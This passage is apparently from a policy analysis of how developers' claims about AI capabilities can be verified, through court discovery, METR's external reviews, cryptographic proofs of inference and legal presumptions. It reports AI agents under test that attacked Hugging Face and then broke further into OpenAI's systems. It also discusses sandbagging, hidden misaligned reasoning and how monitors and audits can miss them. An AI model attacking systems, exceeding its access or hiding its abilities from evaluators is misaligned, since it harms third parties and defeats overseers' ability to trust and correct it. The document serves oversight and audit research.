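The developer supplies the estimates of how hard a search is and what it might reveal, and it knows much more than the judge about both. In the Michigan case, which concerned software that wrongly accused people of benefit fraud, the judge needed to hear from both sides' technical staff to tell whether a simple database query was possible. The court still held that the agency could not use its greater knowledge of its own data to obstruct the other side. A judge in an AI case could similarly appoint a neutral expert and require the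 developer to support its estimates under oath.

Judges can also estimate the cost of a search by ordering a small one first. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, an employment case from the early 2000s, some of the evidence was in emails on backup tapes that were expensive to restore. The court had the parties restore a sample before it decided on the rest, and then made the claimant pay part of the cost. A developer could likewise search 1% of its training data and report how long it took, which would give a good estimate of the cost of a full search. The results would also be a fair guide to what a newspaper with millions of articles might find, but not to what a novelist might find, because a book that appears once in the data has only about a 1% chance of being in the sample.

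With these changes, the test works better as a list of questions than as a formula. A developer that objects to one kind of access must say what it would offer instead, and the judge can ask whether the alternative would prove the same thing. OpenAI's sandbox might have done badly on that question, because the publishers had to search unfamiliar data with less expertise than OpenAI, which had collected it.

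### People who can't yet bring a claim

The test is much less useful to someone who only suspects that a developer used her work. Its baseline depends on a legal claim, and in both of Cen and colleagues' examples, the claimant already has some evidence. The publisher can point to copied articles, and a rejected job applicant has signs that the software screens out people like her. A US court can dismiss a complaint that lacks plausible facts before discovery begins, so a novelist with no suspicious output may never reach the test.

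She may not need much evidence for her case to go ahead, however. Derek Mobley, who sued Workday for discrimination, received one of his rejections at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after applying. The court found that the speed and pattern of his rejections made automated screening plausible enough for the case to go ahead. A canary that ranks first among 1,000 strings would be far stronger evidence of training use than Mobley's rejections were of automated screening. But older books have no canaries, and a model often can't reproduce an obscure book even if it was trained on it.

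Cen and colleagues cite a proposal by the legal scholars Samuel Issacharoff and Geoffrey Miller to make defendants disclose key facts before they can ask a court to dismiss a case. This would help authors, because a developer that wanted the novelist's suit dismissed for lack of evidence would first have to search its training data for her book. People might then sue just to get a free search, but a developer with an index of its data could answer most of these suits cheaply, and an author whose book wasn't in the data would have little reason to continue.

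## Judging a developer's own evidence as an outside reviewer

Most claims about a model's abilities never reach a court. A developer that wants to release a model usually publishes its own evidence that the release is safe. An outside reviewer may then rerun the tests, check the written argument, or investigate after something has gone wrong. METR has done all three and describes the terms of its reviews in unusual detail, so its work is a good guide to what a reviewer still has to take on trust.

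### Rerunning the tests

METR spent three weeks testing GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in August 2025. It concluded that the model was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to mislead them about its abilities, or to keep itself running outside human control. According to OpenAI, METR put the model's 50% time horizon at about 2 hours 15 minutes, in line with the long-term trend.

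METR could measure that itself. It couldn't tell from outside whether OpenAI had a much better harness, or had trained the model in a way that hid its abilities. It therefore gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", a series of questions that only the developer could answer. OpenAI's answers included these assertions:

- It had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities.
- It had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
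- The abilities METR measured fitted the increase in computing power used for training.
- It knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results.
- It knew of no elicitation technique or internal tool that drastically improved performance.

In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR says the developer's answers made it more confident that its results were not misleading. Even METR's own checks relied on those answers. An AI monitor read 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging, but that finding is reassuring only if training had not taught the model to hide reasoning about sandbagging.

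Three months later, METR took the same approach to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. METR grouped OpenAI's answers under five assumptions and said that it had "not independently verified these statements" and was assuming they were true. If each assumption independently had a 97% chance of being right, the chance that all five were right would be about 86%. A false assurance would remove part of the argument for METR's conclusion, though the conclusion could still be right.

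A developer that has never looked for a better harness can truthfully say that it knows of none, so a reviewer should ask what the developer tried as well as what it found. METR could partly check whether a better harness existed by running the model in OpenAI's Codex harness, which seemed to do worse than METR's own. But to check an assurance about training pressure, METR would have needed training records or interviews with the staff who ran the training.

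METR also had little time to evaluate GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI took five days to answer the most critical questions about the model. On 12 November it told METR that a bug might have affected the version under test and that METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR collected its main results after that notice and sent OpenAI a draft report two days later.

Testing just before release can also come too late. METR noted that if it had found GPT-5 dangerous, the best time to add safeguards would already have passed, because a model can cause harm before release, either inside the company or if someone steals its weights.

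The public saw less than METR did. Sato, a member of METR's staff, said the published GPT-5 report left out details and exact wording of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato said these omissions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. Still, readers had to rely on a summary of answers that METR itself had taken on trust.

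### Checking the written case

A reviewer who checks a written case mostly accepts the developer's evidence and asks whether it supports the conclusion. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and all less capable Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, agrees with that conclusion but finds Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it.

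Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for its models, so its case relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its harness and tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have given the same answer. With the 9% threshold from the earlier example, a regulator would release the model if the first employee was right and hold it back if the second was.

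METR also thought the survey's wording could push employees towards low answers. They could see from its title and opening that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. Anthropic followed up with the five employees whose initial answers implied more risk, to clarify what they meant. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

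People may be poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them faster.

Two more objections concerned the argument itself. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for other fields, such as biology, without explaining why automation would reach those fields later. It also ruled out only full automation. If AI ran all the experiments while people chose the research direction, progress could still speed up enormously.

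METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report. METR's own tests suggested that the model was not capable enough, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. Two months earlier, METR (2026) had similarly agreed with Anthropic that the same model was unlikely to sabotage its users or developer, but it called several supporting claims weak and said it would have been less confident without weeks of public use. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release doesn't yet have evidence from public use.

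The burden of persuasion matters even when the developer is right. According to METR's summary of its original review (METR (2026)), it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. A developer that bore the burden and offered only that evidence would probably not have met it. A reader could easily miss this, because METR calls a problem "critical" only if it makes METR disagree with the main conclusion, and it used that label for none of the problems it found.

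METR sent Anthropic two versions of the review on 27 April. The updated version allowed for two corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the 16 had not directly answered the question. Anthropic had also left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements to the harness. In response, METR dropped one significant objection and one minor one, but it did not change its verdict on the evidence, and it recommends reading the original.

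Access to Anthropic helped METR find a gap in the evidence. Anyone could object that 16 people is a small sample, but METR learned only from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of them had not answered.

METR still had to trust that Anthropic had shared the evidence against its case as well as the evidence for it. METR also didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to keep the supporting material out of the public report. It had better access in one respect for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), because Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions. A reviewer who has both can tell the public whether the redacted passages would change a reader's assessment of the report.

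### Investigating an incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI first agreed to two days and later invited them back twice.

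The investigators agreed to answer seven questions about which models were involved, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and whether the test had contributed. OpenAI added the last question and set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. Those dates excluded earlier incidents during training and a later stage in which agents broke further into OpenAI's systems. The investigators also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its plans to fix the problem, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. With a scope this narrow, readers could get the wrong idea of the whole incident even if every answer was accurate.

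The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's records, so they had to request data. On their first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that the set might be incomplete, OpenAI ran a simpler search for every agent that had used a particular message board. The investigators eventually reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, of which the first batch made up about a fifth.

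The investigators then tested whether anything important was still missing. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. The results suggested that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. Other reviewers could also check one of a developer's records against another, but this works only if the record used for the check is complete. The investigators thought the board's record was probably complete but couldn't rule out changes to it.

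The investigators could not rerun the main model to see whether it would behave the same way under other conditions, because OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. They also had to rely on OpenAI's attestation that the transcripts were unredacted, though they noticed no sign of redaction. Because they had so much text and so little time, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although that model had also taken part in the incident. Its analysis included mistakes that they did not catch for some time.

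According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had said in July that a thorough investigation would need to include running all the models involved, seeing complete transcripts and interviewing staff, and could take weeks or months. The investigators did speak to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

### Who can change or stop the report

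Even a reviewer with excellent access may not be free to publish what she finds. The terms for publication have varied a good deal between METR's projects.

| Project | Who could redact | Who could stop publication |
|---|---|---|
| Test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 2025 | OpenAI, through its review of the post | OpenAI could block conclusions that depended on non-public information |
| Review of Anthropic's automation case, 2026 | Anthropic, though it made no redactions | Anthropic had a general veto, which it did not use |
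| Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | Each company, for information about itself | No company, but each could withdraw silently beforehand |
| OpenAI incident, 2026 | OpenAI, for anything non-public except the general scope and terms | No separate veto described, but OpenAI could redact most of what the investigators learned |

The third and most ambitious project was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. The public report did not need the companies' approval, although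 METR sent them a draft a week before publishing it.

The right to withdraw silently is the weakest of these terms. If a fifth company had joined, received a worrying private report and left, readers would see the same four names and not know that anyone was missing. Naming all the participants at the start would mostly solve this. The same problem arises when developers hide bad results, because readers can't tell them from developers that never ran a test.

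METR also marked redactions in the report only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. The report may therefore describe the industry fairly but be of little use to a regulator who wants to know which company to worry about.

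OpenAI made redactions after the Hugging Face incident partly to protect trade secrets. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 extracts of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators adjusted some of its emphasis and tone in response. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

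Critics said that an investigation on these terms was not independent. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, the only people to examine the incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". Others objected that a company has too much power over what investigators write if it can redact their report and decline to invite them next time. Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI in a letter whether it had restricted the information available to METR and Redwood.

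METR concedes much of this. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced their drafting and redactions. They still stand by their conclusions and think OpenAI's openness set a strong precedent. METR has also defended OpenAI's reviews of its test reports, saying that OpenAI was checking for confidential information, that the reviews changed no conclusions, and that such checks are reasonable. But in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

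The critics are right about the terms, but the reviews still appear to have had some value. METR published its criticism of Anthropic while Anthropic held a veto, and OpenAI gave the investigators much more data than it had first offered. Even an unused veto can shape a report, because the reviewer knows what might provoke it. Readers should therefore give more weight to the criticisms in such a report than to the absence of criticism. A criticism that survived the developer's review is probably well founded, but the reviewer may have left others out because they didn't seem worth a dispute.

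Readers can't easily fill the gaps by asking the reviewers. Under the policy described in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), staff should base any comments about AI companies only on public information.

### Testing without an agreement

A reviewer who signs no agreement with a developer can publish freely. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of them done in partnership with developers. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. METR didn't need permission to evaluate those models, but it had no assurances about how the developers had trained them.

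A tester without an agreement has to use a closed model through its public interface and accept the developer's terms of service. *Silent Updates* (2026) notes that OpenAI's terms restrict "competing-system benchmarking", which limits outside verification. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 also gives safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" without saying which dated version it tested. If an outsider gets a worse score, OpenAI can reply that she tested a different version, and she cannot show otherwise.

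In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for this kind of research. Developers would promise not to take legal action against researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety testing. Safety tests often look like misuse because the tester has to ask for things a model should refuse, so researchers need both promises. A promise not to sue is little help if the developer closes the researcher's account halfway through an experiment.

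Longpre and a larger group followed this in 2025 with a proposal for reporting flaws, which Charnock and colleagues cite in their work on access. The proposal borrows from software security, where outsiders have long reported weaknesses to the companies responsible for them. Researchers would use a standard report, developers would run programmes to receive reports and protect the people who send them, and a shared system would pass each report to other developers whose models might have the same flaw.

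A standard report would also help with the burden of production. If it gives the exact version, the prompts and the number of attempts, the developer can repeat the test and has little excuse for ignoring the result.

Adoption is at best incomplete. In August 2026, *Silent Updates* still described the restriction on benchmarking, and a safe harbour that covered only security flaws might not remove it. A safe harbour also would not give anyone the deeper access needed to support a claim of absence.

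### Making reviews more independent

One remedy is to label reviews by thoroughness. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four assurance levels, and auditors are more confident in their conclusions at each higher level. A "limited assurance" audit typically takes a few weeks, and the auditor gets API access to several versions of the model and a small amount of non-public information. A "moderate assurance" audit takes months at least. The auditor gets grey-box access, unredacted safety cases, samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company allocates its computing power, and interviews with staff.

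By these standards, METR's three weeks with GPT-5 would count as limited assurance at most, and its six days at OpenAI were shorter still. Labels would make it harder for a developer to present a brief test as a full audit. METR has already had to correct this impression in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, which explains that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude was not an audit, since METR lacked the access for a proper evaluation and had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies. The label should also cover who controls publication, since an auditor could spend a year inside a company and still be subject to a veto.

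Another remedy is to place evaluators inside companies for a fixed period. METR's *Updates* describes two such exercises in 2026. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and two researchers from METR and Redwood later did the same at OpenAI. The evaluators found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. A checklist would have been much less likely to reveal them, because a developer can't disclose a weakness it doesn't know about.

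Embedded evaluators also learn more secrets, which gives the company more to redact, and they may come to sympathise with the people they work beside. A company could reduce these problems by agreeing on the length of the stay and the rules for publication before the evaluators arrive. It should not be able to end the stay early because of what they find.

Government testers could work without a developer's invitation if the law gave them the power to enter. The experts quoted by Common Dreams want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony after serious incidents and bring in specialists such as METR. They argue that no US agency now has both the authority and the expertise to do this. CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* describes a different model in California, where the legislature has advanced SB 813, a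 bill that would set up a framework for independent verification organisations. A government tester has interests of its own, such as protecting a national industry, but it doesn't depend on the developer for its next job.

The last remedy is independent funding, because an auditor paid by the developer has a reason to please it. METR is funded mainly by donations, along with a small contract from the European AI Office. It accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, but it does use large amounts of free computing from the companies. In the Hugging Face investigation alone, it used about $400,000 of OpenAI's credits.

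METR could probably have paid the $400,000 bill. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new commitments from donors over six months, and the bill is less than 1% of that. But only OpenAI could provide the transcripts and let METR process them ten times faster on the last visit than on the first. Independent funding protects a reviewer's income, but the developer can still refuse to let her back in. As long as access is voluntary, the risk of losing it probably puts more pressure on reviewers than the risk of losing income.

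### Six questions to ask about a review

A good review answers all of these near the beginning. If it doesn't, a reader should assume the less reassuring answer.

| Question | More reassuring | Less reassuring |
|---|---|---|
| What was the scope? | The reviewer chose the questions and dates | The developer chose them, or left out related incidents |
| What access did the reviewer have? | Models she could run and records she could search | Summaries, or a sample the developer selected |
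| How long did she have? | Enough time to repeat tests and follow up on surprises | A few days, or a new version of the model just before the deadline |
| Who could redact? | The developer, but only for specific secrets, with every redaction marked | The developer, for anything non-public, with few marks |
| Who could stop publication? | Nobody, and the reviewer announced the project at the start | The developer, by a veto or by withdrawing silently |
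| What did the reviewer take on trust? | A list of unverified statements, and how the conclusion would change if each were false | No list, which rarely means that she verified everything |

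## Proving a test result without handing over the model

A developer rarely wants to send its weights to an auditor, who could leak them. The auditor doesn't want to send her test questions to the developer, which could train the model on the answers. Both still have to trust the score, but if the developer runs the test, the auditor can't tell whether it used the right model.

Cryptography and secure hardware offer ways to check a result while keeping at least some of this secret.

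| Method | Developer supplies | Auditor supplies | What she can check | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | A fingerprint of the weights, before the test | Nothing | Later evidence concerns the same weights | The weights |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The commitment, the answers and a proof | The questions | The committed model gave those answers | The weights, but not the questions |
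| Secure hardware | The encrypted model | The encrypted test | The hardware's signature on the model, test and score | The weights and the questions |
| Proof about training data | A commitment to the data, and often saved versions of the model | Texts or training steps to check | The data led to these weights | Depends on the method |

### Fixing the model in advance

To make a commitment, the developer runs the model's weights and a random number through a function that produces a short string, then publishes the string. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the developer can't find different weights that match it. The commitment stops the developer from swapping models after the test, but it isn't evidence of what the model can do.

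The developer has to commit to a model before it sees the test questions. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a developer who knows the test data beforehand can obtain a valid certificate of over 99% accuracy for a model that scores below 30% on fresh data of the same kind. Six of the nine published schemes it examines are at least partly vulnerable to this. The paper's remedy is test data independent of the model and its training data. An auditor therefore needs new questions whenever the developer has seen the old ones.

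### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. Here the statement is that the committed model gave certain answers to certain questions, and the private information is the weights.

The developer converts the model to exact integer arithmetic and records every intermediate number. It then encodes these numbers as polynomials, which satisfy certain equations if every step was correct. Two different polynomials of degree d in one variable agree at no more than d points, so if the checker picks a random point from a set of q, a false equation passes the check with probability at most d/q. The system in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) draws most of its points from a set of about 10³⁷, so even if d were a million, the chance would be at most about 1 in 10³¹.

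Early versions worked only for small models or took a long time. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues proved that models with private weights had reached stated scores on public test data. *DiFR* (2025) cites zkLLM, a 2024 system for language models that took 986 seconds to commit to a 13-billion-parameter model and another 803 seconds to prove one pass of text through it.

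Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces a much faster system, FlashProve. It works on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. Maverick appears to be the largest language model with a full proof. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) adapted the larger DeepSeek-V3, but measured only some of its components.

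*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. FlashProve then handles about 110 tokens per second on one GPU, and checking the proof of a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds. At 110 tokens per second, proving a test with 1,000 questions of 1,000 tokens each would take about two and a half hours.

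Solberg's system proves a 4,096-token request to Qwen2.5-32B for 6.4 cents, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge. A developer that used it on a closed model would leak the weights after about 20,000 proofs, so the system suits open models.

These proofs take little enough computing time for question-and-answer tests, but too much for the long hacking tests that matter most for assessing dangerous abilities. Proving one attempt of 100 million tokens would take FlashProve's GPU more than 10 days, even at the speed Anthropic measured. The proof would probably run slower than that, because Anthropic used windows of 1,024 tokens, and Solberg's longest test had 16,384. A proof of the model's computation also wouldn't show that the simulated network or the model's tools had worked properly.

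An auditor also has to check what a proof covers. According to Solberg, FlashProve by default checks only one token, the model's most likely continuation of the text. That token could be the whole answer to a multiple-choice question but only a very small part of an essay. An optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser rule.

The integer version differs slightly from the model the developer serves. The most likely next token differed between FlashProve's version and the ordinary 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. This may matter little for an average score. In Solberg's tests, the integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, a general knowledge test. The difference matters more for a particular reply, because one changed token can change the rest of the reply.

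### Testing inside secure hardware

With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer still sees the questions, because it has to run the model on them. Secure hardware can protect both the questions and the model. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a computer whose encrypted memory even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit of this kind. The chip signs a description of the software it has loaded, so both parties can confirm that it is the agreed program. The developer then uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads her encrypted questions and marking code. The program runs the test and publishes only the overall score and a signed record that ties the score to fingerprints of the model and the test. Users can later talk to the model in a similar environment, which runs a model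 only if its fingerprint matches the audited one.

The prototype built by Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 at under 2 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. The researchers expect GPUs with secure hardware to cut the overhead to as little as 5 times.

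The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU and the uncompressed one 58.9%. If the test had been for a dangerous ability, the lower score would have favoured the developer, and the signature would still have been valid. The auditor should therefore insist on testing the full model or measure how much ability the compression removes.

Everyone also has to trust the hardware's maker, which was Amazon in the prototype. Repeating the audit on hardware from several makers would make a false score harder to produce, but a flaw in any maker's hardware could leak the weights or the questions. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends zero-knowledge proofs when the parties will trust only cryptography and want evidence that others can recheck later. Secure hardware is the better choice for an auditor who wants to reuse secret questions.

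### Proofs about training data

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extended zero-knowledge proofs to training. The developer commits to its data and its weights, then proves that training on the data produced the weights. A rights holder could then ask whether the committed data included her work. The method kept the data and weights secret but revealed the model's architecture, and it covered only image classifiers and simple recommender systems.

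*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed checks that take less computation. The developer commits in advance to the random seed used in training, so it can't pick a convenient one afterwards. The checker then relies on the model's tendency to temporarily overfit to text it has just trained on. If the model trained on a novel at a certain point, a version saved soon afterwards should predict the novel's text unusually well.

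It is harder to show that the developer used no other data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a method in which the developer hands over saved copies of the model's weights from different points in training, with a list of the data used between each copy and the next. The checker repeats parts of the training to see whether each copy leads to the next. Repeating all of it would mean training the model again, and the developer may not want to reveal the weights.

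Full proofs are still far too slow to cover an entire large training run. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for a 512-token challenge, on models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. If every 512 tokens of a trillion-token training run needed 130 seconds, the proof would take about 8,000 years on one machine.

Developers can already use a simpler method, publishing a cryptographic commitment to their original training files when training ends. If an author sues two years later, the developer can search those files under supervision, and the commitment shows that the developer hasn't removed her book in the meantime. It wouldn't show that the developer had included every file it used.

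### Is the tested model the one in use?

A sound result for the tested model may not apply to the model the public uses. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, studied providers that secretly substitute a cheaper model for the one they advertise. The workshop report *AViD Workshop 2026* singles out proof of which version is running as feasible and commercially useful, partly because an auditor could use it to check whether earlier test results still hold.

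The developer could prove every reply with FlashProve, but that would take 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary use of the model. Proving one reply in 1,000 would add only 7% to 9% to the GPU time. If the developer used another model for 10% of its replies, 100 randomly chosen proofs would almost certainly reveal the substitution. Someone other than the developer would have to choose which replies to prove, after the developer had sent them.

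An honest developer might fail such a check, because the integer version would sometimes have written a different reply. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, avoids this by checking random pieces of the computation that really took place, with an allowance for rounding. If a fraction σ of the computation is faulty, the chance that k random checks all miss it is

(1 − σ)ᵏ.

With a threshold of σ = 0.5 and k = 105, this probability is about 1 in 4 × 10³¹. But a developer that stays below the threshold passes, so at the default setting it could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every reply. Lowering the threshold to 10% makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work. Song demonstrated the system mainly on small models.

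*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) sampled even more sparsely, proving 5 of the 163 chunks of a computation by Llama-2-70B. Only three of the five were chosen at random, so the proofs would have had about a 2% chance of detecting a single faulty chunk other than the two non-random ones.

A statistical test can look for substitution without the provider's help. *API-TAIL* (2026) measures how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it:

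z = (surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation of the surprise.

The surprise is the loss used in membership inference, summed over the reply's tokens instead of averaged. Honest providers use different settings, so the test first adjusts for any shift that affects all the replies. It then counts the replies with z above 3 and raises an alarm if there are too many.

The researchers tried this on 26 honest services offering one of two open models, and none set off a false alarm in more than 6.9% of audits. With 200 requests, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting 10% substitution in 13 of 16 settings. These are the chances of detection for Qwen3.8-27B, with requests like those of an ordinary user:

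| Model substituted | 5% of replies | 10% of replies | 25% of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows concern the same older model, so the result can depend heavily on who runs the substitute. Two earlier tests had no power against 10% substitution when the researchers calibrated them the same way. One came from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), where it was the best of three at detecting complete replacement. But no test in that paper could reliably detect versions of Gemma and Mistral with their weights rounded to 8 bits.

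An alarm from these tests is fairly good evidence of substitution, but a pass is weak evidence that nothing has changed, especially after a minor update. The tests also require the advertised model's weights, so an outside party can't run them on a closed model. The developer could score the replies for that party, who would then need proof that the developer had used the right weights.

### Packages of internal evidence

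A developer might also give a reader selected evidence from inside the model. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, July 2026) tested a format for this. Each package contained numbered entries with a source, a short text and caveats. Some entries listed internal features that were active as a small model, Gemma 2 2B, processed a passage of AI policy. Others showed which words its output was tending towards partway through its computation, or how its output changed when someone altered its internal activity. Some were plain-language guesses at what the activity meant.

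A second AI model then wrote an audit report on each passage, citing entries by number. A reader could check whether each cited entry existed and whether it supported the finding. The check for support was essential. When Yoo secretly swapped in internal evidence from a different passage, 39 of 60 reports were still largely correct about the policy but badly misused the evidence, and only 3 of those 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak.

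The AI could read the passage itself, so it didn't need the internal evidence to reach a sound conclusion. Internal evidence from the right passage didn't improve the reports either. They were about as accurate as reports based on the text alone, but their claims were less closely tied to the text. The experiment used small models and provides little evidence about human auditors. Still, an auditor who receives such a package should try Yoo's swap, because if her conclusion stays the same with another case's evidence, the package wasn't supporting it.

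### The part of the burden a proof can carry

Even a perfect proof shows only that a certain model produced a certain result. It doesn't show that the test was hard enough, that the harness was good or that the model was trying. The proof would be just as valid for a low score from a sandbagging model. A proof also couldn't replace most of the assurances that METR had to accept from OpenAI, because a calculation can't show whether a developer knows of a better way to elicit an ability.

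When a developer claims that a model lacks an ability, a proof can meet the burden of production only for the fact that the model got a given score on a given test. The developer still has to persuade the regulator that the score reflects what the model can do.

A proof is much more useful for showing that a model *can* do something than that it can't, because one real success is enough. If a model writes a working attack or recites a chapter of a novel, a proof that the committed model produced the text shows that the tester didn't use another version or invent the transcript. But only the developer of a closed model can generate that proof, so the accuser needs either the developer's cooperation or a rule that requires the developer to provide a proof for any reply the model has sent.

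## Setting a default for when proof is missing

People often have to make decisions about a model before anyone has good evidence. The developer may not have run the right test, someone may have deleted the training records, or testing may be unable to settle the question. The law then needs a default, and legislators mostly choose among four devices.

A rebuttable presumption lets one side prove an easy fact in place of a hard one. Once a court or regulator accepts the easy fact, it also accepts the hard one unless the other side produces enough evidence against it, and the amount required varies. In US federal civil cases, a presumption ordinarily shifts only the burden of producing evidence, so the claimant can still lose if the developer offers a reasonable answer.

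An adverse inference works similarly, but the trigger is misconduct involving evidence. A duty to disclose makes the developer hand over information but doesn't determine what follows from it. Approval before release keeps a model off the market until an authority allows it.

| Device | What sets it off | Who loses if nobody proves anything |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuttable presumption | Proof of a simpler fact | The developer once the simpler fact is established, otherwise the party relying on the presumption |
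| Adverse inference | Proof that a party withheld or destroyed evidence | The claimant, unless she can prove this |
| Duty to disclose | A request, a release or an incident | The claimant, though the developer may pay a penalty for silence |
| Approval before release | The developer's wish to release a model | The developer |

An approval law also has to settle what happens if the authority misses its deadline. If the model can then go ahead automatically, the default has in effect changed from blocking it to allowing it.

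### What missing records are worth

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a novel was in a model's training data, and the developer has deleted the records. If 60% of developers that used the book would delete such records, and 30% of developers that did not use it would delete them to save storage, the deletion raises the chance only to 33%. But suppose the novel's author can show that the developer deleted the records because of her claim. If perhaps only 5% of developers that did not use the book would do that, and the figure for those that did is still 60%, the chance rises to 75%.

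In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them meant to deprive its opponent of them. For careless losses, the judge can order milder remedies if the loss has hurt the other side. The rule covers only records that the party should have kept because it expected or faced litigation. A developer that deletes its training files every month, before anyone threatens to sue, may therefore face no such presumption. The publishers suing OpenAI have asked for a presumption of this kind about missing chat logs.

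Even an inference that decides the case against a developer may not deter it from deliberately destroying records. Suppose the developer would certainly lose $50 million in court if it kept its records, but the author would have only a 10% chance of winning that amount without them. If courts catch half of those who destroy records and always rule against them, destruction still costs the developer only $27.5 million on average. Courts would have to add a $45 million penalty in the cases they catch to remove the financial incentive.

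### The EU's presumption about powerful models

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model falls into this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Testing for these would raise the problems of elicitation and sandbagging, so the Act presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.

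A common approximation is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

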